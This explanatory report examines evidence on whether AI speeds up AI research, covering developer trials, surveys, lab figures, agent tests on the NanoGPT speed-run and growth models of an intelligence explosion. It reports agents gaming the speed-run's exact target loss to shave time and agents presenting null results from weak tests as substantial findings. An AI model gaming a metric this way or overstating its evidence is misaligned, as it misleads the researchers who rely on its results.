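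*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial that was much closer to ordinary work. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool or none, and most chose the Cursor editor with one of Anthropic's Claude models.

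The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best, probably because someone with five years' experience of a program can often make a change faster than she can explain it.

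AI research resembles this trial in some ways and the web-server task in others. A laboratory's main training code is large and its maintainers know it well, but researchers also write many short programs that they run for a week and throw away. Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Their trial ended in June 2025, so the models it tested are now several generations old.

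### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks now took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new participants, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

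METR considers these results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that would forbid it for half their tasks. Among those who did join, 30–50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The true saving is 22%, but if she keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure 5%.

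Other problems also made the results harder to interpret. One participant finished none of the tasks where METR had forbidden AI. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long the first task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept the rules. METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger than the measured one but can't say by how much.

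The refusals suggest that the tools had become more useful, but people can like a tool that doesn't save them time. The programmers in the first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Some said that working with it took less effort, which is a sensible reason to use it but doesn't speed up research.

### What people report about themselves

Surveys give higher figures. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median answers on how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

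AI tools can speed up tasks more than they increase the value of the work, because people spend more time on tasks that have become quick. For example, a researcher using an agent might build an interactive chart of her results in an hour instead of the two working days it would take by hand. That is 16 times as fast, but she would never have built the chart without the agent, and it may improve her project only a little. The increase in value is a better guide to the pace of research, though people find it harder to estimate.

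There are good reasons to doubt even the figures for value. Respondents thought AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the programmers in the first trial were working more slowly with it. The two groups did different work, but the contrast is still a reason for doubt. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

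Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented. On the other hand, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep using AI for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because respondents didn't have to pay.

### More code without more progress

Studies inside companies usually count output instead of timing tasks. Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, covering 4,867 programmers. Those who used Copilot completed about 26% more pull requests (batches of changes submitted for review).

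Becker and colleagues warn that such counts can rise without any gain in productivity. AI may write longer code that does the same job, and a programmer may split one piece of work into several pull requests. In their own trial, programmers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work when AI was allowed, but took longer to finish, so counting only lines would have suggested a large gain.

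Much research code tests ideas that turn out not to work. The two leading NanoGPT contestants whom METR interviewed said that most of their time went into failed ideas. One estimated that he spent about 20 hours tinkering before he saw a promising sign for a single record. Once an idea worked, the rest was usually quick, and one late record took only ten minutes. Faster coding would have shortened each failed attempt, but the contestants would still have had to come up with the ideas.

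In the 100-hour project, writing code four times as fast would cut the coding from 30 hours to 7.5 and the total to 77.5, making the project 1.29 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 1.43 times as fast. A researcher who correctly reports that she codes four times as fast could therefore be completing her project less than a third faster.

### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies have started to publish figures about their own use of AI. Outsiders can't check the ones below.

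| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 4× | Staff's estimate of their own productivity gain, for the Mythos Preview model |
| Anthropic | about 8× | Growth in lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | over 80% | Share of approved code written by AI, May 2026 |
| Anthropic | 26% | Share of R&D work that AI does with only high-level supervision, August 2026 |
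| OpenAI | 100× | Growth over six months in the share of research compute used for coding inference |

The fourfold gain appears in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. According to METR, the figure comes from a Slack poll of 130 people. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. But in the same system card, only 4 of 18 respondents thought that Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of work on the software around it.

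The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of total output. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now writes 20 while Claude writes 80, AI writes 80% of the code, but the company produces no more code than before. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged lines shows that output grew, but line counts were misleading in Becker's trial.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to cover research as a whole, not only code. Chan and colleagues report that the share of work done by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. AI's share of the progress could also be much smaller than its share of the work, because a company is likely to hand over its easiest work first and agents may be doing extra jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do.

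The share in OpenAI's figure grew 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. If it started at 0.1%, for example, it reached 10%. The growth shows that OpenAI's staff think coding agents are worth a lot of computing power, some of which they could have used for experiments, but it doesn't measure what OpenAI gained from the agents.

Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, in a test cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time, while Claude models released in 2025 only tied with them. If this result holds up, it matters more than the counts of code, because people have mostly kept the job of choosing what to try next for themselves.

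In July 2026 OpenAI said that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this contribution. The claim may be true, but without a description of the work, nobody outside OpenAI can judge how hard it was.

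### Agents on the NanoGPT speed-run

Outsiders can test what agents achieve without human help. The NanoGPT contest suits this well because METR has estimated that each 1% reduction in training time takes about $2,500 of human labour, at $150 an hour. METR gave agents the record program from March 2026, which took about 86 seconds to train its model, and let each agent spend up to $10,000 on computing and model use over five days.

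METR compares people and AI agents using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both make equal progress. For example, suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for $500 and then finds nothing more. With a budget of $1,000, the agent is the better choice, since a person would achieve only 0.4%. With $2,500, the person would also reach 1%, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500.

Running such an agent a second time does not produce another 1%. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent picks apples cheaply but reaches only the low branches, which are bare after the first run, while a person with a ladder can keep picking.

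The agents' progress did mostly flatten out in this way. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Their scores seemed to improve because training times vary by chance and the agents kept the best of many scores. When METR reran the programs, the gains disappeared. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made real improvements of about 1.5% and 1%, equal to one or two typical human contributions. At METR's rate, people would have achieved about 4% for $10,000.

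The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human progress, which is very uncertain:

| Cost of a 1% gain made by people | Horizon of GPT-5.5 | Horizon of Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

Even the highest of these is much smaller than the roughly $250,000 of labour that METR estimates people had put into the contest by April 2026.

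METR also asked the contest's maintainer to review the agents' main changes. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of them, and particularly liked a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying the timings in its own logs. People often make that sort of improvement. Most of the other changes were "fiddling with knobs", in the maintainer's words, and less likely to help with other models. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the program, largely by adjusting the same few settings.

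The maintainer rejected some changes because they exploited the contest's exact target loss. One stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of the target. That cut the time by half a percent, but it would be useless to someone who wanted a good model.

The test probably understates what agents can do now. METR gave each agent 32 GPUs, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost in most runs. A setup that used the GPUs more sparingly would have cost less, but METR doubts that it would have found much larger gains. The starting program already included some improvements made by AI, which left fewer easy ones to find. The Decoder notes that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which came out later.

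Other groups have reported better results. Kirgis and colleagues list a large automated search by the company Prime Intellect, which says its agents beat its human baseline on the speed-run. Recursive's system, which reportedly set the June record, cut the time by 3%, twice as much as Opus 4.8 did. Comparing it with people would also require knowing what it cost and how many attempts failed.

### Two research questions and two rejected papers

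In the speed-run, the agent can tell whether a change has worked by timing the run. Much of AI research has no such simple test, because the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. Earlier tests of AI on this kind of work relied on peer review. For instance, the system AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But reviewers often disagree, and a developer who can generate papers easily could submit many and report only the successes.

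Kirgis and colleagues found two groups who had submitted papers to the 2026 NeurIPS conference but hadn't yet made them public, and gave each paper's main question to an agent. One paper was about personas, and the other was about TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data. The agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs for experiments and access to the web. It couldn't look up the answer because the papers weren't public, and the people who later graded its paper had spent months on the same question.

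The agents did all the engineering without help. They also proposed research directions close to the ones the original researchers had chosen. Yet both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

The agents' main weakness was judging what counts as evidence. They tested their ideas on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated, found no effect and presented this as a substantial result. A small test can easily miss a real effect, so finding nothing in one proves very little. An experienced researcher would have looked for better data or admitted that the question was still open.

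The two agents had enough time and money to do better. Each gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and did not fundamentally change its approach in the remaining five and a half days. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They had AI reviewers check their drafts dozens of times but never got an acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. Both final papers also broke the conference's formatting rules, although the agents had clear instructions about length.

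Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. However, neither paper was borderline, and Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software. Better models or instructions might fix some of these failures. For example, teaching a model to spend its whole budget seems much easier than teaching it to recognise a weak experiment.

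Agents have done better on research problems that a program can score. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which agents working alone found better solutions to an AI safety problem than people had. The problem was how to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one, and the agents could measure each attempt by how well the stronger model performed.

### People and agents working together

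In laboratories, people direct agents and check their work, but none of these tests measures that arrangement. METR expects people and agents together to do better than either alone if people use the tools well, but the 2025 trial shows that they don't always do so.

The gain could be larger than the length of a single project suggests. In the illustrative 100-hour project, the researcher spends 60 hours on coding, data and thinking, and the other 40 are computer time. If agents did all the coding and data work, each project would take only ten hours of her time, so she could direct six projects in the time one takes now. If checking the agents' work took another ten hours per project, she could direct three. She would then need three to six times as many chips for experiments and as many more questions worth asking.

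If research becomes much faster, models should eventually improve faster too. METR warns that this evidence arrives late, because a company must first use the research gains to build a better model. Larger training runs and more staff also improve models, so faster improvement wouldn't by itself prove that AI tools had caused it.

The companies have records that could answer the question sooner. In a note on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, two of its authors at METR write that laboratories have released a lot of useful data in the past six months and could release much more. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI models, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. OpenAI's 100-fold rise would be much more informative alongside the spending breakdown, as would Anthropic's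 26% alongside the share of advances produced by AI.

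## Whether the speed-ups compound

A company that proved AI had doubled the speed of its research would still not know whether a second doubling would follow. Each discovery gives researchers better tools and a better starting point for the next one, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next may take longer to find.

The economist Charles Jones put both effects into one equation in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Earlier models implied that five times as many researchers would make an economy grow five times as fast. But the number of American scientists and engineers doing research had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, and growth hadn't sped up at all. In the form that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI, Jones's equation is

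new ideas per year = L^λ × A^φ

L is research effort and A is the stock of ideas, here algorithmic efficiency. The exponents are elasticities, so if φ is 0.7, a 1% larger stock yields about 0.7% more new ideas. The growth rate is the year's new ideas divided by the stock, so with fixed effort, doubling the stock multiplies the growth rate by 2^(φ − 1).

| φ | Growth rate after one doubling | Length of the first four doublings, in years |
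|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.81× | 1, 1.23, 1.52, 1.87 |
| 1 | 1× | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1.3 | 1.23× | 1, 0.81, 0.66, 0.54 |

With φ at 0.7, researchers still discover more each year than the year before, but not enough to keep the percentage growth rate from falling. With φ at 1.3, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about 5.3 years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. That can't literally happen because, as Chan and colleagues point out, some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. The equation must stop being accurate before capabilities become infinite, so it is better evidence that growth would accelerate than of how far the acceleration would go.

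When φ is below 1, growth can continue as long as research effort keeps increasing. If φ is 0.7 and λ is 1, for example, a laboratory must increase its research effort by 39% a year to keep tripling its algorithmic efficiency every year.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured research productivity in several industries by dividing the rate of improvement by the research effort behind it. They found that it had fallen steeply. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the chip industry kept to that pace only by increasing its research effort 18-fold.

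In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses this result and similar ones from other fields to argue against runaway AI progress. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet crop yields grew more slowly.

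Ideas for improving chips did get harder to find, but slowly compared with how much the chips improved. Doubling every two years for 43 years makes 21.5 doublings, or a roughly three-million-fold improvement. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about 4.2 doublings. Chips therefore improved by about five doublings for each doubling of research effort. This ratio, the growth rate of the output divided by the growth rate of the effort, is called the return to research. If λ is 1, a return of five implies that φ was about 0.8.

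The results for software are more mixed. In *Estimating idea production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho compared ways of estimating these quantities and applied them to software and whole economies. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this work and later estimates for AI put φ below 1, so software progress would slow down if the number of human researchers stayed fixed. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) lists Epoch AI's estimates of the returns to research for four kinds of program, which range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for problem solvers.

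### When software does the research

Better AI could increase the number of AI researchers, whereas a better chess program does not increase the number of chess programmers. If AI systems did all AI research, a method that halved the computation needed to run one AI researcher would let the same chips run twice as many. Research effort would then double whenever efficiency doubled, and the total elasticity would be φ + λ instead of φ. That sum is above 1 exactly when the return to research is above 1.

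This is a much easier condition to meet. The table below applies it to Epoch AI's four estimates, assuming that λ is 1.

| Software | Return to research | Growth rate after one doubling, fixed staff | Growth rate after one doubling, AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.42× | 0.84× |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.53× | 1.07× |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.61× | 1.22× |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 | 0.82× | 1.64× |

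With a fixed staff, progress slows in all four fields. If the number of researchers grew with the software, progress would accelerate in three of them. So someone who accepts that ideas get harder to find can still expect acceleration after full automation.

Chan and colleagues make this calculation for AI. They take their returns from Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three branches of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and φ is about zero, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace, progress becomes ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

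The estimates behind this are very uncertain. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. A λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would raise discoveries 2.6-fold, although duplicated work usually keeps the increase below twofold. The return to research depends only on the ratio of λ to 1 − φ, so λ could be lower without changing the return. But if λ were 0.5 and the return stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly four years instead of a year and a half. It would also require efficiency to rise about 16-million-fold, compared with about 360-fold in the original calculation, and physical limits might well stop progress before then.

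Chan and colleagues raise other doubts themselves. The estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the progress credited to better algorithms may have needed the extra chips, which would make the true return lower. But most of the estimates leave out gains from the later stages of training, which would make it higher.

#### Twenty million researchers

The automated workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a set of AI research tasks lasting up to eight hours, models produced about 500,000 tokens per attempt. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than today's models, and that the company would use all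 its capacity for generating text on research, leaving none for customers.

The standard model also treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) rejects this as implausible. The paper therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks it can perform at all. Efficiency gains would work like population growth, giving a laboratory more AI researchers, but if none of them could recognise a weak experiment, people would still have to do that.

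If this objection is right and a million mediocre researchers can't replace one brilliant one, then a modest improvement in a model's ability could be worth far more than the standard equation allows.

### Loops that strengthen one another

Better software can also speed up research in other fields, such as chip design, and progress there can in turn help software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this network of fields in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and derive the condition for growth to accelerate.

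Suppose a 1% increase in the stock of ideas in either software or chips raises the rate of discovery by 0.5% in that field and by 0.3% in the other. If both stocks grow by 1%, discovery in each field rises by 0.8%, which is less than 1%, so growth slows. If the effect on the other field is 0.6% instead of 0.3%, discovery rises by 1.1% and growth accelerates, though neither field's growth would accelerate on its own.

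When both fields have the same own elasticity, the total is that elasticity plus the square root of the product of the two cross-elasticities. In larger networks, the total is the dominant eigenvalue of the table of elasticities. If each field's own elasticity is 0.5, and chips help software with an elasticity of 0.6 but software does nothing for chips, the product is zero and the total remains 0.5. This was roughly the situation when AI researchers first took up graphics chips. If software also helped chip design with an elasticity of only 0.1, the total would rise to about 0.74.

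Companies can strengthen one another in the same way. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that shared improvements can make research as a whole self-amplifying even when no single organisation's loop would be on its own. If so, the leading laboratories weaken the combined loop by keeping their methods secret, although each may gain from doing so.

Davidson and colleagues also include a financial feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. For the economy as a whole, this link still looks weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The link is much stronger within an AI company, which can spend its revenue on chips without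 waiting for the rest of the economy to grow.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume full automation of software research, which nobody has achieved, but automation of only 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years. The result holds even if some tasks are hard to automate, as long as automation spreads to them quickly enough. Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow research down.

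### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough when research teams consist of people using AI, as most still do. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests. Different models have taken different tests, so Epoch AI estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. It set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

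Acceleration requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

1. The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
2. The second number is how much research effort rises, in proportional terms, when models gain one ECI point. This is the unknown.
3. The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. Tenfold more training compute has gone with about 15 more ECI points, and the calculation assumes that tenfold better algorithms would do the same.

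If the return to research is 1, research effort must grow as fast as efficiency just to keep progress steady. One ECI point corresponds to about 15% (1/6.5) more efficiency, so each new point has to increase research effort by about 15% to keep progress steady, and by more than that for the speed-ups to compound. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to keep progress steady.

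Cunningham and colleagues estimate the size of the effect since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, there was no clear evidence that AI saved engineers time. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point (ln 4 ÷ 16). The gain would have had to be nearly twelvefold to reach the threshold.

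#### The weakest numbers

The fourfold gain is the least reliable figure. Staff reported it themselves and probably overestimated it, and they were judging Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. METR's survey found gains of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of people's work. Using those gains instead lowers the result to between 2% and 4% per point, and the loop would then need to be about four to seven times stronger. These figures also cover only people's work, which is one part of research. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a 9% gain in labour productivity adds only about 3% to the total.

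The return to research is also uncertain, but the error could be in the opposite direction. The return depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, and estimates of that growth differ widely. The table shows the threshold recalculated with the growth of research effort held at threefold a year.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
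|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5× | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10× | 2.10 | 7% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold falls to 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. But the tenfold estimate covers a more recent period than the threefold one, and research effort may also have grown faster in that period. OpenAI's use of coding agents, for example, was rising very quickly. If effort grew fivefold a year, the threshold would be about 11%.

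Cunningham and colleagues treat 6.5 as the best-measured of the three numbers. But it depends on the assumption that better algorithms help small and large models equally, which Gundlach and colleagues' work calls into question.

They also describe a way to estimate the gain per ECI point without asking anyone how productive they feel. Older studies of the trade-off between training a better model and running one for longer imply that one point is worth about as much as 15–30% more AI workers. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI workers gives the gain per point. If that share were 20%, the gain would be 3–6%. For the gain to reach 15%, the share would have to be at least half, and perhaps all, of research spending. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the real share. The 15–30% figure is also rough, since it combines two studies of different tasks and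 generations of models.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Suppose staff were 1.3 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after all 16. The gain over the last eight would average 14% per point, almost at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is increasing. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but could become so soon.

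### Where the forecasters disagree

Forethought gives odds for what would happen after AI had fully automated each kind of work, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles:

| Loop | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software alone | about 50% |
| Chip technology alone | about 65% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| Chip production alone | about 80% |
| All three | about 90% |

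The estimate for software rests on a return to research of about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. For chip technology, Forethought starts from a return of about five, close to what Moore's law implies. It reduces this to three because labour is only part of the research effort, then doubles that to six because better chips also allow more capable models. Because returns are falling, it then lowers the figure to about four. Chip makers may also be approaching physical limits, which would reduce it further. Chip production gets the highest odds because twice as many robots could build twice as many factories, but someone must first develop robots that can build a chip factory.

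If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one would work on its own would be 96.5%. Forethought's estimate of 90% is lower partly because the loops could fail together. For example, greater intelligence might do little to speed up research that is mostly waiting for experiments, which would weaken all three. Forethought calls the analysis a rough research note, and the percentages are judgements, so they are a more reliable guide to which loops it considers stronger than to the actual odds.

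#### Many researchers at once

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) questions the equation that all these forecasts share, in which doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and some of those steps must wait for others.

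He proposes that a field can use only a limited number of researchers at once, and that the limit rises as people invent better ways to divide and combine work. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents is one such invention. If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts still hold. If it rises more slowly than that but still faster than the technology improves, growth accelerates later than forecast. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

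AI systems that do research have an advantage over human researchers because each new copy starts with the same knowledge as the others, so nobody has to train it. But identical copies also make the same mistakes. Trammell thinks Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. METR's speed-run trial is slight evidence of this problem, since one agent made hundreds of variants of the program mostly by adjusting the same few settings.

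Trammell doesn't claim to know which case applies, but he still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT, for a fixed time to see at what size extra agents stop helping.

#### How much evidence the claim needs

Thorstad criticises people who expect machines to exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice, which requires very fast growth over a long period. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that claims this large need extraordinary evidence, and that fast growth today is not enough because fast growth often stops. A 1960 projection had the world's population becoming infinite in 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations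 projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Forethought uses the same history for the opposite purpose. The world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion, because more people came up with more ideas for growing food. Forethought agrees that such growth always levels off eventually. Both sides therefore accept that acceleration can happen and that it ends, but they disagree about how much progress AI would make before then.

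His argument works well against Bostrom's model. It is weaker against the more modest claim that AI progress might become several times faster for a few years, which doesn't require intelligence to grow by many orders of magnitude. The evidence from Moore's law doesn't help him much, because a return of five is far above the level an automated loop would need to accelerate.

#### Company scientists and forecasters

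The paper by Chan and colleagues carries weight partly because its signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Chan and colleagues write that the gains from automation haven't yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for the 15% calculation, so their paper isn't independent confirmation of it.

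"Intelligence explosion" can also mean, more loosely, years of progress compressed into months or less. Crossing the threshold is necessary for this but not sufficient. With a total elasticity of 1.05, each doubling of efficiency would make progress only 3.5% faster, and the pace would take 66 doublings to rise tenfold.

Forecasters have been more cautious. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, gave 8%. Both groups answered before most of the recent growth in the use of coding agents. In May 2026 Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. The two forecasts are compatible, because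 a system could build its successor without the successor arriving any sooner.

### A spurt or a lasting acceleration

A loop can cross the threshold and then fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. It is likely to help most where a program can check the result quickly, such as making the same calculation run faster. Some of these improvements are tightly limited. If a routine already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip. As AI exhausts such gains, the parts it can't improve make up a growing share of the cost.

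Development time can also end a spurt of faster progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that once research is very fast, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly gains can build on one another. Suppose a company spends nine months on research and three months on training for each new model. AI systems doing the research could cut the nine months to almost nothing, but each model would still take at least three months. Chan and colleagues mention two ways around this: repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and making training more efficient. It is unclear how much either would help.

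An acceleration can also be narrow. AI systems might become extremely good at optimising algorithms, and so at speeding up their own development, while improving much more slowly at work whose results are hard to check. Software and mathematics would then advance quickly while most of the economy would change little, at least until the narrow systems found a method that helped with everything else.

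Even a temporary speed-up would leave AI systems permanently better. Suppose efficiency normally doubles every year, so eight doublings take eight years. If total elasticity is instead 1.3 for the first four doublings and 0.7 for the next four, and the first doubling still takes a year, progress speeds up to 2.3 times its original pace, then slows back to that pace. Efficiency still rises 256-fold, but in six years instead of eight. For the first three years, it would rise exactly as it would at the start of a lasting acceleration.
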